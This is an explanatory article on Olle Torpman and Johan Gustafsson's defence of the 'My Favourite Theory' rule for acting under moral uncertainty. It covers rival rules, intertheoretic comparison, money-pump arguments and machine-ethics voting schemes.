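# Olle Torpman's Defence of "My Favourite Theory" under Moral Uncertainty

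## Acting when unsure which moral theory is true

My Favourite Theory is a rule for people who are unsure which moral theory is true. It allows them to do whatever the theory they find most credible permits, even if other theories they take seriously forbid it. The Swedish philosopher Olle Torpman and Johan Gustafsson defended the rule in a 2014 paper. They asked what a morally careful person may do when two theories she takes seriously disagree and she must act before settling which is right.

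MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord (2020), in *Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Alice, who has £20 to spend. She could eat at a pleasant restaurant, or she could pay for four insecticide-treated bed nets that would protect eight children against malaria for two years. Alice knows these facts, but she doesn't know how strong her obligations to distant strangers are, so she doesn't know whether she is morally permitted to buy the meal. More information about malaria would not help her. She is morally uncertain, meaning that she has some credence in more than one moral theory. A credence is a degree of belief, which philosophers write as a number from 0 (certainly false) to 1 (certainly true). The numbers make it possible to check an argument, although people's moral beliefs are not that precise and MacAskill and colleagues do not assume that they are.

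Moral uncertainty differs from uncertainty about the facts. Abelard Podgorski compares a doctor who cannot tell whether a risky drug will cure her patient or kill him with a diner who hesitates between chicken and falafel because she cannot tell whether animals have moral status. The doctor doesn't know what effect the drug will have, whereas the diner could learn everything about the chicken's life and death and still not know which meal to choose.

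The standard way to handle factual uncertainty is to weight the value of each possible outcome by its probability and choose the option with the highest expected value. A case that Frank Jackson devised in 1991, retold by Christian Tarsney, Teruji Thomas and William MacAskill in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2024), shows why people find this attractive. Jill, a physician, can prescribe one of three drugs for a patient with a minor skin complaint. Drug A will very probably relieve the complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure it completely and the other will kill the patient, but Jill cannot tell which is which. If a full cure is worth 100, a partial cure 90 and death −100, and the partial cure is treated as certain, drug A has an expected value of 90 and drugs B and C each have an expected value of 0. Jill should therefore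 prescribe A, although she is certain that it is not the best drug for the patient.

If moral uncertainty works in the same way, the most likely verdict is not always the one to act on, and My Favourite Theory faces a problem from the start. Much of the dispute is about whether moral uncertainty does work this way.

Some philosophers think that moral uncertainty makes no difference to what a person ought to do. Brian Weatherson argues that someone who acts on her credences in moral theories must be moved by a wish to do the right thing, whatever that turns out to be. He regards this as a fetish about rightness that displaces concern for the things that matter, such as other people. Elizabeth Harman argues that if moral beliefs determined what a person ought to do, ignorance of basic moral principles would excuse wrongdoing, and she holds that it does not. MacAskill and colleagues reply with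 a case in which every theory that a person gives any credence to forbids one option and permits another. There is surely something to be said against her choosing the forbidden option, even if the true theory, which she has never considered, favours it.

Gustafsson and Torpman call a choice morally conscientious if a morally careful and minimally rational person could make it under moral uncertainty. Someone can choose conscientiously and still do wrong if the theory she trusted is false.

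### Three rules

My Favourite Theory makes conscientiousness depend on a single theory. *Second Thoughts About My Favourite Theory* (Gustafsson 2022) states that an option is a morally conscientious choice if and only if some theory permits it and the agent has at least as much credence in that theory as in any other. If two theories tie for the most credence, she may follow either. The 2014 paper has more complicated versions to deal with ties. Gustafsson observes that many people already live roughly this way, calling themselves Kantians, libertarians or utilitarians and trying to do what their theory requires.

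Under My Favourite Option, the nearest rival to My Favourite Theory, the agent chooses the option most likely to be right. She works out how likely each option is to be right by adding up her credence in all the theories that permit it. The two rules can recommend different options when there are three or more theories. Suppose someone has credence 0.4 in a theory that permits only keeping a promise, and 0.3 in each of two other theories that permit only breaking it. She keeps the promise under My Favourite Theory but breaks it under My Favourite Option, because the probability that breaking it is right is 0.6.

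Unlike both of these rules, a third rule, maximizing expected choiceworthiness, takes into account how much is at stake. MacAskill and colleagues use "choiceworthiness" to mean the strength of the reasons to choose an option. The rule extends Jill's reasoning from drugs to moral theories. One multiplies each option's choiceworthiness on each theory by one's credence in that theory, adds up the results for each option, and chooses the option with the highest sum. Gustafsson calls this maximizing expected moral value. In *Why Maximize Expected Choice-Worthiness?*, MacAskill and Ord (2018) remark that philosophers often treat it as the default view, though they had offered little positive argument for it.

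### One choice, worked through

Gustafsson uses a case with two options and two theories. With particular credences filled in, it looks like this:

| | Theory 1 (credence 0.6) | Theory 2 (credence 0.4) | Expected choiceworthiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Option A | 5 | 1 | 3.4 |
| Option B | 4 | 4 | 4 |

A follower of My Favourite Theory chooses A, because she has more credence in Theory 1 (0.6) than in Theory 2 (0.4), and A is better than B on Theory 1 (5 versus 4). A follower of My Favourite Option also chooses A, because it has a 0.6 chance of being right. Someone who maximizes expected choiceworthiness chooses B, because the expected choiceworthiness of A is 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 and that of B is 0.6 × 4 + 0.4 × 4 = 4.

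The rules split because she loses one unit by choosing B if Theory 1 is true, but three by choosing A if Theory 2 is true. A modest lead in credence for Theory 1 does not make up for that threefold difference. Once her credence in Theory 1 passes 0.75, A also has the higher expectation, and the rules agree again.

The calculation that seems to many people to refute My Favourite Theory treats the difference of 3 under Theory 2 and the difference of 1 under Theory 1 as amounts of the same thing, and it is not obvious what justifies this. Gustafsson assumes that each theory measures value on an interval scale, as a thermometer measures temperature. Such a scale fixes the order of the options and the ratios between differences, but not the size of the unit. Theory 2's values could therefore just as well be 0.1 and 0.4 instead of 1 and 4, without changing anything about the theory, including how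 it ranks the options. With these values and the same credences, the same rule gives A 3.04 and B 2.56, so it now favours A.

The rule needs an exchange rate between the theories. In this example, B wins only if a unit on Theory 2 is worth more than half a unit on Theory 1, and neither theory specifies how their units compare. Gustafsson, who compares the problem to exchanging money, objects that there seems to be no non-arbitrary rate. The lack of a universal scale of moral value doesn't trouble him, because currencies can be traded without a master currency.

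Gustafsson borrows an example from John Broome involving two theories that seem similar. Total utilitarianism ranks outcomes by the sum of everyone's well-being, and average utilitarianism ranks them by the average. The obvious way to compare the theories is to treat one unit of total well-being as equal in value to one unit of average well-being. But in a world of eight billion people, giving one person one more unit of well-being raises the total by one and the average by one eight-billionth. At this exchange rate, average utilitarianism would have almost no influence on most choices, however much credence a person had in it. Gustafsson finds any other rate arbitrary and even less plausible.

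Theories that differ more are harder to compare. Someone who can save five people by killing one might divide her credence equally between classical utilitarianism and a theory that absolutely prohibits killing the innocent. To maximize expected choiceworthiness, she would have to know whether four extra deaths are as bad according to utilitarianism as one forbidden killing is according to the other theory.

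Hedging, which means letting the size of the stakes count as well as the probabilities, still has intuitive support. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, co-written by a prominent defender of expected choiceworthiness, gives the example of someone who has a credence of 0.49 that the members of some animal species have moral standing. An action would benefit a human being very slightly and harm those animals massively. My Favourite Theory permits the action, which seems reckless. The example is good, but it is an easy case for hedging. The two views may disagree only about whose suffering counts and agree about how bad a given amount of suffering is, in which case they share a unit. It is much harder to find a shared unit for a utilitarian and a Kantian.

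### The debate before 2014

Catholic theologians argued over a version of the problem in the seventeenth century. The Jansenists held that a person must avoid any action that has even a small probability of being wrong. The Jesuits were more permissive. They held, for instance, that a person may act if the principle permitting the action is at least as probable as the one forbidding it. My Favourite Theory gives the same verdict when there are only two principles to consider.

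Secular philosophers returned to the subject late in the twentieth century, often with abortion in mind. In a 1989 paper on "subjectivization" in ethics, James Hudson concluded that a person torn between two moral theories cannot hedge between them, because she has no way to compare their units of value.

Gracely (1996), in *On the noncomparability of judgments made by different ethical theories*, concludes that one should act on the most defensible ethical system because the strength of moral judgments cannot be compared across systems. He concedes that showing a system is the most likely to be correct does not yet show that anyone should act on it. That system might modestly support an action that a less plausible one strongly condemns, and caution then seems to favour holding back. He answers that ethical systems see the moral world in fundamentally different ways. "Modestly" and "strongly"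 are measures internal to each system, so comparing them across systems is "intrinsically invalid", and there is no valid way to say that the condemnation outweighs the support.

Gracely's premise is not enough to establish that conclusion. If comparisons between moral systems are invalid, the argument for caution fails. But My Favourite Option does not need such comparisons either, and Gracely's example cannot distinguish it from My Favourite Theory, because the two rules always agree when there are only two systems and each allows just one course of action. Brian Hedden (2016) also held that the problem of comparison cannot be solved, but he concluded that what a person ought to do does not depend on her moral beliefs at all. A defender of My Favourite Theory therefore needs a further reason to prefer it to the other views that do without comparisons. Gustafsson and Torpman tried to supply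 one with an argument about series of choices.

Ted Lockhart, who opposed the rule, coined the name "My Favorite Theory" in *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000). Gustafsson describes the label as disparaging. Lockhart favoured a version of maximizing expected value and proposed a way of putting different theories on one scale. Jacob Ross in 2006 and Andrew Sepielli in 2009 developed the expectational approach further, each with his own account of how theories might be compared. The literature on moral uncertainty was still small in 2020, when MacAskill and colleagues counted one modern book and fewer than twenty articles that treated the topic at length. When Gustafsson and Torpman took up My Favourite Theory, the main published case for it was a six-page paper by Gracely. Gustafsson abandoned the rule in 2022.

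### Olle Torpman

Torpman began his doctoral studies at Stockholm University in 2009 and wrote the 2014 paper during them. For a time, moral uncertainty was also one of the subjects of his dissertation. In the preface to the dissertation, *Libertarianism and Climate Change*, Torpman (2016) recalls that before October 2013 his draft was "nothing but a mishmash of notes" on moral uncertainty, ethical subjectivism, the value of humanity's survival and other topics, and that he seriously considered giving up. He then found a new subject through a graduate course on libertarianism in Lund. In the preface, he also thanks Gustafsson and Nicolas Espinoza for supporting "my excluded work on moral uncertainty". He defended the dissertation in May 2016.

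Since then he has worked mainly on climate ethics. According to his profile at the Institute for Futures Studies, a research institute in Stockholm, he was an assistant professor at the Swedish University of Agricultural Sciences from 2018 to 2021, has published a textbook on environmental ethics, and has served as an expert for Miljömålsberedningen, the Swedish parliamentary committee on environmental objectives. He is now an associate professor of philosophy and leads the institute's project *Conservative climate justice for a sustainable transformation*, which runs from 2024 to 2028.

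## Comparing stakes across moral theories, for people and for machines

A standard objection to My Favourite Theory is that it ignores how much is at stake according to the second most credible theory. Gustafsson and Torpman discuss this objection in their 2014 paper, using the example of a person with 0.51 credence in one moral theory and 0.49 in another. Her choice is a minor matter according to the first theory and a grave one according to the second, but My Favourite Theory lets her follow the first alone.

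MacAskill and Ord use the same credences in a fuller case. Someone could seriously harm many people to prevent a slightly greater harm to another group. She has a credence of 0.51 that doing harm is no worse than allowing it, in which case holding back would be slightly wrong. She has a credence of 0.49 that the difference matters a lot, in which case going ahead would be gravely wrong. If she follows My Favourite Theory, she goes ahead. This makes her two percentage points more likely to act rightly than if she held back, but it exposes her to a 49% chance of a grave wrong instead of a 51% chance of a slight one. MacAskill and Ord find this morally reckless.

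Gustafsson and Torpman answer, much as Gracely had, that the objection depends on an intertheoretic comparison, a claim that a difference in value on one moral theory is larger or smaller than a difference on another. They argue that nobody has shown how to make such comparisons without arbitrary choices, and they reject three proposals for doing so. Rejecting these three can't rule out a fourth, but it does leave the critic with the burden of providing one.

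### Three ways to set an exchange rate

Lockhart proposed treating moral theories as equals in each choice by counting the best available option as equally good on every theory and the worst as equally bad. This is easy to apply, but it doesn't help the critic in the case above, because it removes the difference in stakes that the critic wanted to count. With only two options, one is the best and the other the worst on each theory, so the gap between them is one unit on both. The expected value of doing the harm is then 0.51 and that of holding back is 0.49, so Lockhart's method gives the same verdict as My Favourite Theory.

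MacAskill and colleagues also reject the method. They compare two forms of utilitarianism, one that counts only humans and one that counts all sentient creatures and values an animal's life at half a human's. Suppose the possible worlds are an empty one, one with 100 humans, and one with 100 humans and 800 other animals. The third is worth 100 on the first theory and 500 on the second. It seems natural to say that a human life is worth the same on both theories and that the world contains more value if animals count. But if the best and worst worlds must be equally good and bad on both theories, the third world's value on the second theory has to be scaled down from 500 to 100, which reduces the value of the 100 humans from 100 to 20. Someone who came to care about animals would then have to conclude that humans matter a fifth as much as she had thought.

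Andrew Sepielli proposes using blame to compare how wrong acts are under different theories. Roughly, an act judged by one theory is as wrong as an act judged by another if a person would blame someone equally for each, supposing the relevant theory were true. MacAskill and colleagues point out that she may just be a forgiving person, or that the truth of one of the theories might depress her so much that she would hardly react to anything. Asking how much she ought to blame doesn't help either, because a utilitarian decides that by the effects of blaming, which need not match how wrong the act was. MacAskill and colleagues think the best version asks how much blame would be fitting. It still doesn't explain where precise degrees of fitting blame come from, and without them there is no unit for comparing wrongness across theories.

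Jacob Ross suggested looking for common ground, a pair of options whose difference in value is the same on both theories. That difference can serve as a shared unit for measuring everything else on either theory.

Gustafsson and Torpman's objection to this uses three theories. Each pair of theories has some common ground, but each pair has it in a different place. Write u1, u2 and u3 for the worth of one unit on each theory. Gaps of the following sizes lead to the equations in their argument:

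| Pair of theories | Size of the shared gap | Equation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 3 | 2 units on Theory 1, 1 unit on Theory 3 | u3 = 2u1 |
| 1 and 2 | 1 unit on Theory 1, 2 units on Theory 2 | u1 = 2u2 |
| 2 and 3 | 1 unit on Theory 2, 2 units on Theory 3 | u2 = 2u3 |

Each of these seems harmless alone, but together they give u3 = 2u1 = 4u2 = 8u3. That is possible only if u1, u2 and u3 are all zero, which would mean that nothing matters on any of the three theories.

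The derivation is valid, but it shows only that the three equations can't all be true of theories on which something matters. A critic can reject any one of the equations by denying that the two theories agree about that gap. But she needs a reason to reject that equation and keep the other two, and the idea of common ground doesn't provide one.

MacAskill and colleagues raise a problem for the method using just two theories. Annie and Betty are both 16, and a rescuer can give each of them nine more years. A utilitarian adds up years of life. A prioritarian gives more weight to benefits for people who have had less, for instance by adding up the square roots of the years. Both hold that saving the second girl adds as much value as saving the first, and on an early version of the method, which Sepielli spelled out, that equality fixes a common unit. Saving a girl is worth 25 − 16 = 9 to the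 utilitarian and √25 − √16 = 1 to the prioritarian, so one prioritarian unit equals nine utilitarian ones. But if Annie and Betty are 64, the prioritarian's gain is √73 − √64, or about 0.54, and one prioritarian unit equals about 16.5 utilitarian ones. The exchange rate between the two theories therefore changes with the girls' age. Sepielli has since withdrawn the proposal because of this objection.

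Christian Tarsney has tried to repair it by looking for shared kinds of reasons instead of shared gaps. If two theories both value beauty, he proposes assuming that, other things being equal, beauty matters equally on both. A circle of three theories threatens this version too. Suppose that a unit of pleasure is worth a unit of knowledge on the first theory, a unit of knowledge is worth a unit of beauty on the second, and a unit of beauty is worth two units of pleasure on the third. A unit of pleasure then seems to be worth two units of pleasure. Tarsney replies that a person with these beliefs is irrational unless she also has some explanation of why pleasure is worth more on one theory than on another. MacAskill and colleagues think this begs the question, because the sceptic claims that such a person needn't have any view about how the theories compare.

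### The case for counting stakes

Gustafsson and Torpman's opponents agree with them about much of the existing work but disagree about what follows from it. MacAskill and Ord argue that the lack of a good general account of comparisons is no reason to deny that any comparisons are true, because some are obvious. Peter Singer's argument that people in rich countries must give much of their money to the poor departs from common-sense morality only on that point, so giving to Oxfam surely matters more if he is right than if he is wrong. Another example is utilitarianism and a variant that counts everyone's well-being except Richard Nixon's. It would be very odd if leaving out one man made it meaningless to ask whether everyone else's well-being matters equally on the two theories.

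A sceptic could say that these judgements only reflect how people rank acts. When James thinks extramarital sex is a minor wrong and Jane thinks it is an abomination, perhaps Jane just ranks it lower than he does, somewhere between lying and murder. MacAskill and colleagues reply that rankings alone would leave no room for hedging, which they find plausible. This won't persuade anyone who accepts My Favourite Theory, because the dispute is about whether hedging is plausible. The Nixon example doesn't depend on hedging, and it seems enough to refute the claim that comparisons are always arbitrary.

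MacAskill and Ord use such a comparison in another medical case. Susan has one vial of a drug and two dying patients: Anne, a human, and Charlotte, a chimpanzee. Susan is sure that welfare simply adds up, but she gives equal credence to the view that a chimpanzee's welfare counts for nothing and the view that it counts as much as a human's.

| | Anne's welfare | Charlotte's welfare | Value if only Anne counts | Value if both count |
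|---|---|---|---|---|
| All to Anne | 50 | 0 | 50 | 50 |
| Split the drug | 49 | 49 | 49 | 98 |
| All to Charlotte | 0 | 100 | 0 | 100 |

Splitting the drug has an expected value of 73.5, compared with 50 for each of the other options. But Susan is certain that splitting it is wrong, because another option is slightly better on each view. My Favourite Theory, which lets her follow either view in a tie, permits her to give the whole vial to Anne or to Charlotte but not to divide it. Even Lockhart's method favours dividing it in this case. MacAskill and Ord conclude that no rule can be correct if it permits only options that are best on some theory.

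This case is more damaging than the one with 0.51 and 0.49 because it includes a common unit for comparing stakes, since Susan's two views differ only about who counts. The best reply is probably to fall back on a version of the rule that Tarsney has formulated. One first groups comparable theories and weighs the stakes within each group, then follows the most credible group. Susan's views form a single group, so she would split the drug. But "theory" then no longer means what it did in the original rule, and for many everyday choices the rule now amounts to maximizing expected choiceworthiness.

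MacAskill and Ord also have a positive argument, which is that moral uncertainty should work like any other uncertainty. It makes sense to assign probabilities to moral claims even if moral truths hold necessarily. The thousandth digit of π is necessary too, but someone who hasn't worked it out should still pay up to $1 for a bet that returns $10 if it is a 7. MacAskill and Ord add the case of Sophie, who is deciding whether to eat chicken. She is certain that she shouldn't eat a person, but unsure whether chickens are persons in the relevant sense. She also can't tell whether she is unsure about what chickens experience, which is a factual question, or about what makes something a person, which is a moral one. If the two kinds of uncertainty called for different rules, she might have to spend a lot of effort finding out which kind she had before she could decide.

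The chicken case is persuasive, but the analogy fails on the point in dispute. A doctor who is unsure what a drug will do values both outcomes by the same moral theory, so they come with a common unit, but two different theories don't come with one. MacAskill and Ord accept this. They defend the rule only for cases in which comparisons are possible, and they allow that average and total utilitarianism may not be comparable.

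When stakes can be compared across theories, the theory with the highest stakes can determine the choice even if it is very unlikely to be true. Suppose Doug can save ten lives by telling a lie. He is 99% sure of utilitarianism and has a 1% credence in an absolutist view on which lying is infinitely wrong. If he weights the stakes by his credences, he must not lie, because 1% of infinity is still infinity. But he should also have some tiny credence in a view on which letting the ten die is infinitely wrong, and then the sums are undefined. A follower of My Favourite Theory avoids both problems by acting on utilitarianism and telling the lie. MacAskill and Ord respond that infinite values cause the same trouble under ordinary uncertainty, for example about whether there is a heaven that only churchgoers can enter, and that nobody has a fully satisfactory solution there either. They also suggest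 that absolutism may only rank options, without assigning them amounts of value, in which case it doesn't enter the calculation.

### A universal scale

In their book, MacAskill and colleagues go beyond the easy cases and propose a universal scale of value, modelled on mass. Some philosophers think that facts about mass are ultimately facts about relations, such as one object's being heavier than another. Others think that each object has an amount of mass in itself, and they can make sense of a world just like this one except that everything is twice as massive. MacAskill and colleagues take the second view about choiceworthiness. They think each option has some amount of it, and a given amount is the same quantity whichever theory is true, so amounts can be compared between theories.

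So "utilitarianism" names a family of theories that rank all options and gambles alike but differ in how much everything matters. A version on which everything matters more is an amplified version of the others. The book gives the example of another woman named Sophie, who believes that the welfare of her family and friends counts for more than that of strangers, and then comes to think that everyone's counts equally. She might decide that relationships add no value, so that her family matters less than she thought. Or she might decide that she should be a sister to everyone, so that strangers matter more than she thought. If she followed only her new view, she would make the same choices either way. But disappointment would be fitting in the first case and a new sense of connection in the second, and if she hedged against some other theory, the second version would influence her choices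 more.

On this view, people compare two theories by deciding how much credence to give each version of each theory. MacAskill and colleagues expect them to decide this as they decide other questions in moral philosophy, using arguments and intuitions about cases.

In his 2022 paper, Gustafsson doubts that there is a universal scale but grants it for the sake of argument. He replies that the scale only moves the arbitrariness to how a person divides her credence among versions of utilitarianism that differ in how amplified their values are. The usual arguments for utilitarianism, such as the economist John Harsanyi's theorem about aggregating individual welfare, support the whole family of versions without settling the degree of amplification. Her division of credence is therefore arbitrary, and so are the expected values calculated from it.

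A small change in that division can reverse a decision. In the earlier choice between options A and B, suppose the agent splits her credence of 0.4 in Theory 2 between two versions, the one given there and one with units a tenth the size. B has the higher expected value if she splits it evenly, but A does if she gives 40% of it to the first version and 60% to the second. The arguments for Theory 2 give her no reason to choose one division over the other.

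MacAskill and colleagues have an answer, which depends on why Sophie came to treat everyone equally. If she did so for the sake of simplicity, she should favour the version on which relationships add nothing. If she did so because she thought it an accident whom she is related to, she should favour the other. They also think that some versions are plainly incredible, such as a prioritarianism on which a year of healthy life for a typical person in a rich country matters a million times as much as it does on utilitarianism. So Gustafsson goes too far in doubting that there could ever be a good argument for one version over another. But Sophie gets her answer from her old theory, which shares a part with each of the new ones, and someone torn between utilitarianism and Kant's ethics has no such starting point. That person can perhaps rule out a factor of a million but not a factor of ten, which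 is enough to decide many choices.

Stefan Riedener instead derives the exchange rates from a person's overall judgements about what to do under moral uncertainty, provided those judgements are consistent enough. Gustafsson replies that many different sets of judgements would be equally consistent, and that picking one is again arbitrary. He also takes a simpler objection from MacAskill, that those judgements are what the person wanted to get from the rule.

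### Machines

Gustafsson and Torpman's 2014 paper is about people and does not mention machines. Some researchers in machine ethics have since argued that machines should also be uncertain about morality, because philosophers disagree about which theory to build in. Designers of such machines immediately face the problem of exchange rates between theories, since a program needs actual numbers.

Ecoffet and Lehman (2020), in *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, trained software agents in simple grid worlds modelled on trolley problems, where saving some people may mean harming others. Each moral theory had its own reward function and a fixed credence. They suggest the credences could come from the designer or from a survey. *Computer Says I Don’t Know* (2021) also draws on public views, using a statistical model that represents a society's moral differences as a small number of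 classes with distinct preferences.

The simplest design adds up the theories' rewards, weighted by credence, which amounts to maximizing expected choiceworthiness. But if one theory's rewards are in "utils" and another's are in "micro-utils", the second gets far too much weight. Ecoffet and Lehman therefore require that a theory's influence depend on its credence and not on its scale. My Favourite Theory doesn't need a common scale, but it fails this requirement. With fixed credences, the same theory would determine every choice. Ecoffet and Lehman exclude such a "dictatorship" from the start.

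They tried two voting schemes. In Nash voting, each theory gets an equal number of votes to use over an episode, and its credence determines how much those votes count. This had two faults: raising the stakes for one theory did not raise its influence, and a compromise that was no theory's first choice could not win. Training also often failed to converge. Variance voting replaces the bidding with each theory's own valuations, rescaled so that they vary equally on average over the situations the agent encounters. It was designed to avoid both faults, but adding irrelevant options affected it more than it affected Nash voting. The experiments illustrated how giving weight to several theories can curb the extreme behaviour that comes from following only one.

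Because variance voting averages over many situations, it gives a theory more weight in those where more is at stake by that theory's own standards. Lockhart's method instead gives a theory equal weight in every choice, however trivial. With variance voting, the agent can respond to stakes without anyone having found the true exchange rate between theories, but what it does in one situation depends on which other situations it is likely to face.

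## Keeping choices consistent over time

My Favourite Option also works without comparisons of stakes, and it can look more sensible than My Favourite Theory. Suppose someone has a credence of 0.2 in her favourite theory and 0.1 in each of eight others, and all eight forbid what the favourite requires. If she follows her favourite theory, she does something she thinks is 80% likely to be wrong, so following the other eight can seem better.

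Gustafsson and Torpman answered in 2014 that an agent who always chooses the option most likely to be right can be led through a cycle of choices. Suppose the agent has credence in three theories, which rank the options a1, a2 and a3 differently. A fourth option, a1−, is a slightly worse version of a1 according to all three theories.

| Theory (credence) | Best | Second | Third | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
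| Theory 1 (0.4) | a1 | a1− | a3 | a2 |
| Theory 2 (0.3) | a2 | a1 | a1− | a3 |
| Theory 3 (0.3) | a3 | a2 | a1 | a1− |

She starts with a1, and a trader offers her a2 in exchange. Theories 2 and 3 rank a2 higher, so the swap has a 0.6 chance of being right, and under My Favourite Option she accepts. The trader then offers a3 for a2. Theories 1 and 3 favour this swap, so it has a 0.7 chance of being right, and she accepts again. Finally he offers a1− for a3. Theories 1 and 2 favour this swap, so it also has a 0.7 chance of being right. She now has a1−, although she could have kept a1, which is better on every theory she gives any credence to. This is a moral money pump, a series of choices that each follow a rule but together lead to an outcome that is worse, on all of the agent's theories, than another she could have had. Under My Favourite Theory she would have refused the first swap, because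 Theory 1 ranks a1 first.

An agent who knows that all three offers are coming can avoid ending up with a1−. She can see that if she takes a3, she will then swap it for a1−. Theories 2 and 3 rank a2 above a1−, so she stops at a2. But looking ahead doesn't help against a more persistent trader, as the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz showed for cyclical preferences in 2000. Suppose the trader comes three times and always offers the option that follows the one she holds in the circle. On his last visit she will accept. Reasoning backwards from there, she finds that she will end up with a3 if she refuses his first offer and with a1− if she accepts it. Theories 1 and 2 rank a1− above a3, so she accepts and ends up worse off than if she had kept a1.

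MacAskill and colleagues accept that their account's verdicts can go in a circle from one choice to the next. They say that whether a person then ends up worse off depends on whether she should foresee her choices and pick the best sequence, which they treat as a separate question. But the victim of the persistent trader already foresees her choices. To avoid ending up worse off, she would also have to bind herself to a plan that she will later want to abandon.

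### Four versions of the rule

My Favourite Theory had to be revised before it kept an agent's choices consistent over time. The simplest version gives no guidance when two theories tie for the most credence. The second version lets the agent follow any of the tied theories, so a mink farmer with equal credence in a theory that permits fur farming and one that condemns it could run his farm one day and free the minks the next. In a harsher case from MacAskill and colleagues, John, who is evenly split between a radical pro-life view and a pro-choice view, could sabotage abortion clinics on Wednesday and punish himself for it on Thursday.

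Ties also expose the agent to the money pump again. If the agent had equal credence in the three theories in the table, they could justify the first swap by Theory 2 and the other two by Theory 1.

The third version therefore bars the agent from following a tied theory that she has violated more recently than another tied theory. Once the farmer has run his farm for a day, he has violated the theory that condemns fur farming, so he can't switch to it the next day. This also blocks the pump. At every step the agent must follow a tied theory that she has not yet violated, so while her credences stay the same, at least one tied theory permits everything she has done. The drawback is that, merely because the farmer happened to start by farming his minks, he isn't allowed to free them.

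The fourth version deals with ties, where the favourite theory permits several options. Suppose a theory with credence 0.6 permits both A and B, while a theory with credence 0.4 permits A and forbids B. A is certainly permissible and B may be wrong, yet the third version allows either. That violates dominance, the principle that one option is a better choice than another if it is better on some theories and equally good on the rest. Gustafsson and Torpman break the tie by having the agent consult the next most credible theory, and so on down.

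The final version of the rule sets two conditions for a morally conscientious choice. First, one of the agent's most credible theories must permit the option, and she must not have violated that theory more recently than any other theory tied with it. Second, if some theory requires an alternative instead, a theory at least as credible must require the option over that alternative.

MacAskill and colleagues say their criticisms prompted Gustafsson and Torpman to make these changes. MacAskill and colleagues consider the original faults fixable, though they note that the rule is no longer simple. They think its main problem is deciding what counts as one theory.

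### What counts as one theory

Suppose someone has a credence of 0.4 in deontology, on which some acts are wrong whatever their results, and 0.3 in each of two versions of consequentialism, which judges acts by their results. Deontology is her favourite theory unless she counts the two versions as one, which gives consequentialism 0.6. She might start with a single consequentialist theory and then learn of a subtle distinction that divides her credence between two versions of it. Under My Favourite Theory, she would then have to follow deontology, even though both versions still give the same verdict on the choice in front of her.

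The result is stranger when there are more versions. Someone might have a credence of 0.99 in Kantianism, divided equally among 100 versions, and 0.01 in utilitarianism. Each version of Kantianism then has a credence of only 0.0099, so utilitarianism is her favourite theory.

Gustafsson and Torpman respond with a fine-grained principle for individuating theories. Two views count as one theory for a person if and only if she is certain that she will never face a situation in which they prescribe different things. This makes counting theories less arbitrary. If she is certain that the 100 versions of Kantianism will never conflict in any choice she faces, they form one theory with a credence of 0.99. But few people can be certain of that, and even a remote possibility of conflict splits a theory.

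MacAskill built a counterexample on this, which he and his colleagues repeat in their book. Tracy can distribute resources to produce the largest total benefit, or distribute them more equally and produce slightly less. She has a credence of 0.02 in utilitarianism, which favours the larger total. She splits the remaining 0.98 among 98 versions of prioritarianism, with 0.01 in each, because she isn't sure how much extra weight the worse off should get. All 98 favour the more equal distribution. They disagree only in very rare cases, but that makes them separate theories under the fine-grained principle, so Tracy must follow utilitarianism. Lloyd, in *The property rights approach to moral uncertainty*, uses the same numbers and also finds the verdict implausible.

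In his 2022 paper, Gustafsson replies with a dilemma. If the critic thinks Tracy should choose the more equal distribution because it is most likely to be right, the critic is relying on My Favourite Option, which leads to money pumps. If the critic thinks the 98 versions belong together, then there is a non-arbitrary way to group theories, and My Favourite Theory can use it. Someone might propose the weaker principle that nobody should act on a theory in which she has only minuscule credence. Gustafsson answers that this leads to the same cycles, just as requiring a supermajority makes voting paradoxes rarer but doesn't eliminate them.

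The reply about cycles is correct, but it matters less than it seems to. Each theory ranks the last option in a money pump below the first, so on each theory at least one swap is for the worse. Suppose Tracy accepts a swap only when theories with a combined credence of at least 0.98 favour it. Any one swap is then for the worse only on theories with a combined credence of at most 0.02, so the pump must have at least 50 swaps. A pump of that length is a weak reason for Tracy to do what she is 98% sure is wrong. The critic also doesn't need a general rule, because a counterexample requires only a judgement about Tracy's case.

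In the other half of the dilemma, the versions of prioritarianism belong together. The fine-grained principle is then wrong, and the rule as Gustafsson and Torpman stated it in 2014 is a bad guide for Tracy. Gustafsson doesn't offer a replacement. Tarsney's proposal to group comparable theories would help only if the versions of prioritarianism are comparable, and MacAskill and colleagues point out that the problem returns if they are not.

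Gustafsson also suggests that a bias against theories like prioritarianism may be justified, because they require an arbitrary choice of exact weighting, and arbitrariness counts against a moral theory. But Tracy has presumably already taken that into account in her credence of 0.98, and under My Favourite Theory she would have to count it a second time, so the reply does not defeat the objection from individuation.

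### Expecting to learn

Gustafsson doesn't find the individuation objection very worrying, and he gave up the rule for a different reason. The 2014 argument concerned an agent whose credences stay fixed while she makes a series of choices, but in 2022 he considered an agent who expects to learn something.

She has equal credence in two theories. She knows that a new paper contains a strong argument for one of them, but not for which. Reading it will raise her credence in that theory from 0.5 to 0.6. What she learns will also determine the choice she faces:

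| The argument favours | Option | Value on Theory 1 | Value on Theory 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Theory 1 | Risky | 5 | 1 |
| Theory 1 | Safe | 4 | 4 |
| Theory 2 | Risky | 1 | 5 |
| Theory 2 | Safe | 4 | 4 |

If she follows My Favourite Theory, she takes the risky option in both cases, because in each case it is best according to the theory she finds more credible at the time.

Her credence that the paper will favour Theory 1 and that Theory 1 is true is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Dividing this by her credence of 0.5 in Theory 1 gives a probability of 0.6 that the paper will favour Theory 1 if Theory 1 is true. Before she reads the paper, the plan therefore has an expected value of 0.6 × 5 + 0.4 × 1 = 3.4 on Theory 1, whereas always taking the safe option is worth 4. By symmetry, the figures on Theory 2 are also 3.4 and 4.

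She therefore knows in advance that her plan has a lower expected value than another available plan, whichever theory is true. Gustafsson holds that an adequate rule for moral uncertainty should never require such a plan. Gustafsson and Torpman's usual defence does not work here, because each comparison of 3.4 with 4 is made within a single theory.

It may seem odd that the stakes depend on what the paper says. Gustafsson gives another version in which they depend on an independent fifty-fifty chance event. The safe option is now always worth 6 on both theories. The risky option is worth 7 on one theory and 1 on the other, and chance decides which. A follower of My Favourite Theory takes the risk only when it is worth 7 on her new favourite. With the same shift of 0.1, her plan has an expected value of 5.3 on each theory, compared with 6 for always playing safe.

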